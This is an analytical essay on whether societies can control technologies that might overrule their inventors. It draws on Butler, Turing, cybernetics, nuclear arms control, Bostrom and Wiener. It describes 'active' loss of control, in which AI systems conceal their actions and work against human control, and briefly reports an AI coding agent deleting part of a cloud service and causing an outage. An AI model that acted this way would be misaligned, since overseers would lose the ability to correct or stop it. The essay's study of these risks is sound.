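# Whether societies can keep control of technologies that may come to overrule their inventors

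## What it means for a society to control a technology

A society controls a technology when it can change or stop what the technology does, either beforehand or while it is happening. Societies try to keep control of medicines, cars, power stations and weapons, mostly through laws, licences and design rules. Since the nineteenth century, some writers have raised the possibility that people might build machines that come to overrule them. AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own, and companies and governments have had to treat this possibility as a practical matter.

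Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published the idea in 1863. He had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving there, and the book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he wrote to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever and proposed that people were creating their own successors. Every improvement gave machines more "self-acting power", which would one day be to them what intellect had been to humans. Butler was partly joking (he mentions "a fertile union between two steam engines"), and he did not imagine a revolt. Machines would need people to feed, repair and build them, and people would do so because it was in their interest. Machines would end up in charge, and people would be treated well, as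 horses and dogs are now.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, argued in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", that if thinking machines are possible, they would not die, could sharpen their wits on one another, and would probably soon outstrip human powers. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The comparison is loose, since *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines in *Erewhon* never take control. In a separate BBC talk that year, Turing suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought that humans would still feel humbled as a species.

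People had long feared tools that break or fall into the wrong hands, where the harm comes from an accident or somebody's choice. Butler and Turing described a tool that could itself choose a course of action, including one its maker would have forbidden. In Butler's account, machines prevail because people come to depend on them, while in Turing's they prevail because they think better than people do.

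### Noticing, deciding and acting

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even people who write at length about losing control seldom say what control is. Their account draws on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines, animals and organisations. In this account, control requires a working loop of three steps: notice the state of the world, decide what to do about it, and act. The loop then repeats, starting with noticing the state of the world again, including the effects of the last action. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room.

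The loop can break at any step. A truck driver with the sun in his eyes cannot see the road. Another sees ice but does not slow down. A third sees the ice and decides to brake, but his brakes have failed.

A control loop with no broken links may still be too weak for its job. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces, a principle he called the law of requisite variety. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may not keep a house warm in a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes a reading once a year is useless however powerful its boiler. Volume can also overwhelm a system, so an office that easily handles one request for records may fail when a thousand arrive together. Chin and colleagues add that somebody must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change, and that the parts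 of an organisation must not work against one another.

Such a loop can sometimes span the world. Scientists noticed that CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, were thinning the ozone layer. Governments agreed to ban them and carried out the ban, and the layer has been gradually recovering.

Some theorists doubt that anyone controls anything as complicated as a society. Chin and colleagues discuss two of them, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it, and who recommend watching how it works and shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. Their reply seems fair, but it makes control a matter of degree. If shaping conditions counts, then a government that reduces driving a little through a fuel tax has a little control over cars.

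Their full definition of control is also wider than the everyday one. It is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whatever happens to any particular machine. On that view, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For instance, floods of AI-generated fake evidence could leave a court unable to do its work, even if no AI system was working against it. The narrower sense, the ability to change or stop what a technology does, fits the question of who has the final say over it. The wider sense shows why people would want that say, which is to achieve their goals.

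### Control and oversight

Laws and standards for AI often call for "human oversight" without making clear whether the human can intervene. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which the phrase conflates. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight means watching, reviewing and judging. It can detect a failure, lead to a remedy, or give a company reason to be more careful next time. It can prevent a failure only if it comes with control, because a person who sees a danger must also be able to stop the machine.

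A car's speedometer helps the driver oversee its speed, and the brake lets the driver control it. Fuel injection works too fast for a person to oversee in this way, so engineers control it in advance by building in limits.

Oversight alone can achieve more when the harm can be undone. Banks can tolerate catching some fraud after the money has moved if they can reverse the payment. A fatal crash can't be undone, although a good investigation may prevent the next one. The line between oversight and control also depends on what counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human checking the products at the end. If the system is the production line, the checker provides oversight after the fact, but if it is the whole factory, the checker is part of how the factory controls what it ships.

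### Who controls, and what they control

Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and illustrate this with a delivery truck. The driver controls the truck's speed and direction. The company that employs him sets his route and schedule, and may offer a bonus for meeting a delivery target, but it does not steer the truck. If he skids off the road, he loses control, but the company keeps it because it can send another truck. If he drives over the state line and keeps the parcels, the company loses control even though he still has full control of the truck. The company can also lose control if a serious earthquake stops most of its drivers.

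The state has authority over the company. It doesn't drive the cars, but it can license drivers and set standards for brakes. The only level above states is humanity as a whole, which Chin and colleagues describe as having no defined seat of authority and goals that emerge from the dealings of billions of people. When humanity acts deliberately, it does so through treaties and bodies such as the United Nations, usually slowly.

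These parties also control different things. A party may be able to decide whether a technology gets built, how it gets built, who may use it, or whether it is withdrawn once in use. The truck driver can report bad brakes but had no say in their design. The manufacturer chose the design within the state's rules. A regulator can order a faulty model off the road. But no government could withdraw all trucks without leaving shops without goods, so nobody controls whether trucks stay in use, even if every truck has a competent driver.

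Developers can change or withhold an AI model before release, but they cannot withdraw an "open-weight" model afterwards. They publish the model's trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer then generally has no oversight of what others do with the model, Manheim and Homewood observe, and users can strip out its safeguards by training it further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the resulting spread of risks as irreversible.

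It also matters whom the control serves. The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* retells the story of Jessica, a teenager with an old hand-me-down laptop that she can neither afford to protect nor easily understand. Someone breaks into it and records her through its camera and microphone. The security industry had designed its products for armies and large organisations, and people like Jessica were left to manage on their own. She owns and uses the laptop but has almost no control over it. The essay discusses this concern alongside an engineer's worry that a machine will escape its designer's control. Tighter specifications help the designer, but Jessica needs a say in what gets designed.

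### Four ways of losing control

A society can lose control of a technology because its effects come too fast, because too much depends on it, because rivals build it anyway, or because decisions pass to the system itself. The first three can happen with any technology, including drugs, cars and computers, but the last can happen only with machines that make decisions.

Control fails when a technology moves too fast for anyone to complete the control loop. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, ordinary trading programs with no AI in them reacted to one another in a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. Their owners could in principle intervene, but the damage happened too quickly. Whether a technology is too fast depends on how quickly the people trying to control it can respond. Chin and colleagues note that elections come at fixed intervals while opinion shifts all the time.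 Similarly, a parliament that takes years to pass a law struggles to keep up with a product that changes every few months. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, based a warning about learning machines on this mismatch in speed.

Dependence leads to entrenchment, in which so much rests on a technology that changing or withdrawing it would be very expensive or disruptive. Butler ends his letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once. If people say that this is impossible as things stand, he wrote, it proves "that the mischief is already done". The ability to give up a technology is too strict a test of control, because people who cannot give up trucks can still make them safer. But Butler does identify withdrawal as the first means of control to be lost. Chin and colleagues describe the same problem inside organisations, where a buyer has paid so much for an AI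 system that it hesitates to replace it even after the buyer's goals have changed. Acting early would avoid this problem, but nobody knows early on what the effects will be, a bind known as the Collingridge dilemma.

Rivalry affects the decision whether to build a technology at all. A government may be able to stop its own companies and still fail to stop the technology. Chin and colleagues compare arms races to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by building regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built. They add that the "AI race" may be more rhetoric than reality, and that sellers of the tools may have exaggerated the threat. There is some hard evidence of competitive pressure, though. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, so a company that withholds an ability on safety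 grounds may find a rough equivalent free to download within a year. States can still agree to stop making something, as they did when they banned CFCs.

Decisions pass to machines in two ways, which are roughly Butler's and Turing's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey published in February, calls loss of control "passive" when people rely on AI so widely for decisions that their own control weakens. People can hand over control this way without intending to. Loss of control is "active" when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. The report gives three conditions for the active kind. The systems must have the necessary abilities, such as concealing what they do and carrying out long plans. They must tend to use those abilities against human control, either because someone directs them to or because their training has gone wrong. And people must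 have deployed them somewhere with enough access and permissions to do harm.

The report reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a much lower threshold, the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and taken literally it would cover even a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails.

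Whether an incident counts as a loss of control can depend on which bar is used, as a case described by Chin and colleagues shows. In December 2025 Kiro, an AI coding agent at Amazon, deleted and rewrote part of the company's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. This looks like a loss of control by the lower bar, but by the higher one it was an expensive fault, because the service came back.

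*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the higher bar so that emergency planners can concentrate on catastrophes. That is sensible for its purpose, but such a bar can miss the passive route, in which control may not end on any single day. *Signals in the Noise* describes a loss that builds up through drift and dependency, and the Singapore Consensus likewise includes the gradual growth of AI systems' economic, cultural and governmental influence. A definition between the two bars would count control as lost when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that matter to them. This would exclude the misbehaving chatbot and the 13-hour outage but include a gradual loss once it has gone far enough.

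Machines that act also make the other three problems worse. They can work faster than anyone can check, and a company that lets them decide puts pressure on slower competitors to do the same. They can also deepen dependence by eroding the skills people would need to manage without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of clinicians who had AI help in detecting tumours. Three months after they began using it, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%.

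## Nuclear weapons and whether rivalry rules out restraint, 1945 to the present

The atomic bomb led governments to ask whether rival states could agree not to build a weapon that all of them might want. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. In November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly declared that no adequate defence against the bomb existed and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. If they were right, other countries would eventually be able to destroy American cities.

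In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international controls. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that ran dams and power stations. The best-known consultant was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

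### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants (1946) spent about seven weeks on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They started from the obvious proposal that countries should promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check, and unanimously concluded that this would not work.

The consultants' main reason was rivalry between countries. Peaceful and military nuclear programs involve much of the same work, and a reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for a bomb. As long as countries ran such plants themselves, each would fear that the others were cheating and so have a reason to cheat too. They thought no inspection system could withstand that pressure.

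Inspection would be hard in any case. An inspector at a legal plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium enrichment plant against theft by its own government would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Able engineers would not want the job. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, so its inspectors would not know to look for factories that worked on new principles.

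The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous activities away from countries. They considered an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making a weapon from it. This covered uranium mining and refining, enrichment, reactors that make plutonium, the plants that extract it, and research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contained added material that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

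A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would carry out every activity listed as dangerous. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and large reactors. It would lease denatured fuel to countries and license their reactors. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country would hold a decisive share if the arrangement collapsed.

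The plan cleverly simplified the inspector's job. An ordinary ban would leave uranium mining legal, so inspectors would have to establish what each mine was for. The plan would make any mine outside the Authority's control illegal. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called the opening of such a mine a "red light", because it would be a violation in itself and nobody would have to wait for proof of its purpose. The consultants also thought a country could not hide a secret programme large enough to matter, because it would need so many unusual installations.

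All this depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. If atomic energy could come "from clay or iron", Barnard and colleagues wrote, protection would be far harder. This assumption has held up well. Even a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off.

The consultants' faith in denaturing was mistaken. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, notes that denaturing is not technically possible in the way the plan required. Power reactors in national hands would therefore have been much less safe than the consultants believed. But they had expected to make mistakes of this kind, and wanted the Authority to keep revising the line between safe and dangerous.

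Under the plan, the United States would lose its monopoly sooner. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. But the plan let the United States keep making bombs until a later stage, which the government would choose.

### Baruch's version and why it failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but changed important terms. *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and proposed removing the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members in cases of atomic violations. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which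 left no time for a long debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after an adequate system of control was working.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe two further changes. Baruch shifted responsibility for mining and refining towards private industry, which weakened the most useful feature of the original design. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The United States could then have withdrawn, having learned a great deal and given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to show both at once. According to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

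Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. At the time, only the United States had any. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violators under its own laws.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan was "a dead letter", according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history.

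A fairer proposal would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, says he followed the talks closely but may not have thought agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. American support was also thin. Military leaders wanted the bomb to offset larger Soviet armies, and many officials expected the monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe add that any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to the Soviet Union's survival, a problem that better diplomacy could hardly have solved.

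The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Nobody tried the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, so its failure is evidence of how hard it is to get rivals to adopt such a plan, but not of whether it would have worked.

### Von Neumann's case against bans

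John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped develop both the bomb and the electronic computer, was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he wrote *Can we survive technology?* (1955). In his view, industry had always dealt with the strains of growth by spreading over more territory, but its effects now reached the whole globe and it had nowhere left to spread. He argued that countries could not respond by banning the most dangerous technologies.

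He first observed that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Methods for improving the climate, for example, could also be used for climatic warfare. Governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time, which might be long enough for a military secret, but a ban would have to hold for longer.

Von Neumann argued that a ban on harmful techniques would need worldwide enforcement, because the techniques also have military value and a country that broke the ban would gain an advantage over those that kept it. Only an extremely powerful authority could enforce it, and countries would accept such an authority only if they had already settled the conflicts that made the ban necessary. He added that prohibition went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept it only after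 the disasters they feared had happened.

He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that fear would be enough to do it, because the revulsion that followed the First World War had lasted only twenty years. The alternative he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which would require patience, flexibility and intelligence.

The consultants of 1946 had accepted most of his premises. They agreed that nobody could separate peaceful from military work by its purpose, so they proposed putting the work itself under one owner. The failure of their plan supports his point about authority. His argument is weaker where it treats enforcement as all or nothing. A ban that a few countries break may still keep many others from getting the weapon, and he did not consider how valuable that might be.

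His forecasts, mostly for the period to 1980, have a mixed record. He thought that within a few decades energy might cost no more than air does, and that the chemical industry would become the main user of coal and oil. Instead, oil prices rose steeply twice in the 1970s. Nuclear power supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 1980, roughly the same share as now.

His predictions about automation were much more accurate. Although the machines that impressed him had only up to 10,000 vacuum tubes, he correctly expected computers to run industrial processes and to help with logistics and economic planning.

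Climate control was his boldest and least accurate forecast. He expected people to intervene in the weather within a few decades on a scale that was hard to imagine, because scientists would soon be able to predict the results in detail. Cloud seeding is still done only on a small scale, and its effects are disputed. He also thought that countries would exploit such powers once they had them. The United States did seed clouds over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War, but in 1977, well before any country could change the weather on the scale he expected, governments opened for signature a treaty against hostile changes to the environment.

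Von Neumann suggested in 1955 that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. His estimate was too high for that date, and average temperatures then stayed roughly level until the 1970s. But he had the right mechanism, and total warming has since passed two degrees. He cited the warming as a sign that people might learn to steer the climate, but it has been a side effect that governments have struggled to stop. He also warned that most first guesses about the social effects of technology are wrong, and that warning applies to his own doubts about restraint.

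### How far nuclear weapons spread

Four countries had tested nuclear weapons by March 1963, when President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal.

The main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. The five countries that had tested one by 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to pursue disarmament. The others promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

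Under the treaty, countries keep control of their reactors and enrichment plants, and inspectors check on them. This is close to the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues rejected. Some of their fears came true. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Still, the arrangement has worked much better than Barnard and colleagues' argument would suggest.

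Some countries have abandoned nuclear weapons or the effort to build them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan ended their programmes before they had a weapon.

Rivalry helps explain this restraint as well as the exceptions. Japan and West Germany had the industry to build bombs, but the United States had promised to protect them and backed that promise with its nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programs under pressure from the United States, which also protected them. Many countries could do without the bomb because an ally had it, so their restraint is poor evidence that all countries would give it up together.

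The physical facts that the consultants relied on also mattered. Bomb material does not occur ready-made in nature, and the plants that produce it are expensive and hard to disguise. Distant instruments can detect a nuclear test. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can strike back after any attack, which gives rivals a point at which they might agree to stop.

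They find that AI compares badly on most of these counts, because private companies develop it, its peaceful uses are far more valuable than those of nuclear technology were in the 1940s, and there is no obvious point at which more of it would stop bringing a strategic advantage. They also thought AI development was easier to start and harder to verify. That judgement dates from 2021 and now needs some qualification, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which are easier to find than software. A finished model is still easy to copy, however.

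Countries that already had the bomb showed less restraint. The world's stock reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, then fell to roughly 12,000 as the Cold War ended and treaties took effect. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. China, which the treaty never covered, has been expanding its arsenal.

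Luck has also helped the world avoid nuclear disaster. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1979 a training exercise in the US warning system's computers looked to operators like a real Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Counting nuclear-armed states does not measure these risks, which continue for as long as the weapons exist.

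### Whether competition decides what gets built

Von Neumann's argument is related to technological determinism, the broader view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a sweeping version in *The Technological Society* (1954). He argued that modern societies look for the most efficient method in every field and have hardly any choice once they have calculated which it is, and he described this process almost as if it needed nobody's consent.

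Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, gave a more down-to-earth account in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). A large technical system needs fuel, trained staff and supporting institutions, and people who depend on the system feel obliged to supply them. Organisations may then adjust their goals to suit the machinery they own. People can thus lose control without any machine resisting them, which is close to what Butler feared.

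Neither account explains well why a society that saw this happening could not stop. In 2015 Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote the study of the Baruch Plan, suggested an answer he called military–economic adaptationism. States compete for wealth and military power. Those that reject a technology providing either tend to lose ground, and must then adopt it or give way to states that have. People may be largely free to design a particular machine as they choose, and still find over a century that competition has narrowed their choices. On this view, historians who study individual inventions and determinists who study whole civilisations can both be right.

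Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns cut back on guns from the seventeenth century, when it was at peace and had little contact with possible enemies, and rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue more generally that leaders adopt new technology faster to avoid attack or coercion, and that the pressure depends on how strongly states are competing at the time. If so, a government's freedom to refuse a technology depends partly on its relations with other governments, which diplomacy can change.

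Believing that a technology is inevitable can also add to the pressure. Dotson (2015) examines how people come to see some technologies as unavoidable, and regards this belief as bad for democracy. The belief can also mislead a government about its rivals. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear that Germany would get the bomb first, but the German programme never got very far.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has stated the determinist view without reference to any particular rivalry. His technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could possibly provide, unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops. The conjecture gives no date, so a ban that held for fifty years would not refute it, and the delay could still be worthwhile.

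Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, is about what happens if one of those capabilities is easy to use and terribly destructive. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but the urn may hold a black one that destroys any civilisation that draws it, and nobody can put a ball back. One of his examples takes the consultants' remark about clay and iron to its conclusion: physics turns out differently, and anybody can make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

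Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent their citizens from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. Leaving it could require intensive surveillance and much stronger global government, which Bostrom recognises could become instruments of tyranny. Nobody knows whether such a destructive technology remains to be discovered, but nuclear weapons required rare materials because of physics, not because of any policy.

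### A race worked out in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how rivalry puts pressure on safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, but the same mathematics suits any race with a large prize for finishing first.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

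A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on taking risks. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In an example with µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams compete without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and each can keep gaining by cutting its own safety until both reach a level of 0.5.

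At that point each team can expect 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If one team cut its safety level further to 0.4, it could expect only 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, and going back up to 0.6 would also bring about 0.24. So both stay where they are. Each still wins half the time, but the risk of disaster has gone from zero to 50%. For n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

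The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster under different conditions:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does making the race depend more on skill. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With the importance of skill set at µ = 4 and enmity at e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

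Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that a race can become more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, a team that is only slightly ahead cuts its precautions to keep its lead. This seems to count against the inspections and disclosures on which arms control depends, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs. Teams without this information are also unusually calm in their model, because they know the odds and don't imagine the worst. American scientists knew little about the German bomb programme, and they worked faster because they feared the worst.

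The model also gives teams no way to stay out of the race or sign an enforceable agreement, so it cannot be used to judge whether they could agree to stop. It does show how ordinary competition could lead reasonable people to take a risk that none of them wants. The paper's own suggestions, such as merging projects and building trust, would change the conditions under which the teams compete.

### Technologies that states gave up

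States have passed up some technologies they could have developed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences, and the agreement lasted until the United States withdrew thirty years later. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had made them standard equipment.

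Some peaceful projects ended as well. The United States studied using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas, but closed the programme in 1977 after public opposition and poor results. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, even though Britain and France were building Concorde. Biologists themselves paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s.

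Biological weapons are the most troubling case. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme and ran it for nearly two decades. The treaty had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Von Neumann had predicted almost exactly this. Most other members, however, seem to have kept their promise.

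These cases refute the claim that states build everything they can, but in most of them restraint was fairly easy. Armies had other ways to disable soldiers, and a missile on a submarine was more useful than a bomb in orbit. American officials doubted that germs would be reliable weapons, and they already had nuclear ones. Even South Africa gave up its bombs when the war on its borders was ending and its white government expected to hand over power. There is much less evidence of states giving up a decisive advantage while a dangerous rival was still pursuing it, and in 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to do so.

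## Wiener and Samuel on machines that outrun their makers, 1960

While von Neumann was concerned with what rival states would do with powerful machines, Norbert Wiener asked whether a machine's owner could stop it in time, even if he had no rival. Wiener raised the question in a lecture at a meeting of American scientists in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* published a version of it in May 1960.

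In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which makes them dangerous as well as effective. He was answering the many people who dismissed Butler's warnings by saying that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone into it. They often took this to mean that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and Wiener disagreed with that too. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but they might do so long after it had finished its task, when their criticism could no longer prevent anything.

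Wiener's main evidence was IBM's checkers (draughts) program. After 10 to 20 hours of practice and instruction, it clearly outplayed the man who had written it.

### How the checkers program learned

The program's author, Arthur Samuel, worked at IBM and studied machine learning in his spare time. The program could not simply work out every possible game. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), estimated that this would take 10²¹ centuries, even at three moves per billionth of a second. It looked ahead a few moves instead, scored the positions it might reach, and chose the move with the best result it could expect against a sensible opponent. The score was a weighted sum:

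score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures one feature of the position, such as how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Each w is a weight that sets how much its feature counts.

Small changes in a game-playing program's weights can change which move it chooses. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener imagined a program with weights of 9, 4 and 4 for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, which might just as well have been 10, 3 and 2. Suppose the first move gains two points for command and nothing else, while the second gains one for command, two for mobility and one for pieces. With the original weights the moves score 18 and 21, so the program plays the second. With the other weights they score 20 and 18, so it plays the first.

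Samuel did not know the best weights, so he had the program adjust them as it played. The program saved the score it gave a position at one turn. At its next turn, it looked ahead to calculate a new score and compared the two. If the new score was higher, the old one had been too low, and the program shifted weight towards the features that had counted in its favour and away from those that had counted against it. If the new score was lower, it did the reverse. It based these changes on a running record for each feature, which limited the effect of any one move.

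The program also practised against itself. One version, Alpha, kept changing its weights, while another, Beta, used the same weights throughout a game. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. When Alpha had lost several times, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero to move it away from weights that weren't working.

Samuel wrote 38 features for the program to choose from, without knowing which would matter, and a fixed one for the number of pieces. The program used 16 of the 38 at a time and replaced those that proved least useful. There are about 22 billion ways to choose the 16, not counting the weights each could have. In the first 28 test games, at least 20 features had the largest weight at one time or another.

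Samuel's checkers program developed a style that he had not given it. It never learned to open a game in the conventional way, but it soon played a good middle game. After 28 games it still could not win a particular ending with two kings against one.

If control means the ability to change or stop what a machine does, Wiener went too far in concluding that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could not predict his program's play, but he lost very little control over it, since he could switch it off, read a printed list of its leading weights and return it to an earlier state. Wiener later wrote that Samuel, who was no expert at checkers, learned more about the game and began to win again, but Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that the program still beat him consistently. Either way, losing at checkers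 did no harm, and Samuel had as long as he liked to work out why he had lost.

### The argument from speed

Wiener's argument is much stronger when time is short. An off switch is useless to someone who does not know when to press it, just as perfect brakes are useless to a driver who sees a wall too late. Wiener also compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he does not feel where his limbs are.

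He gave no formula, but his argument amounts to a condition for keeping control:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible
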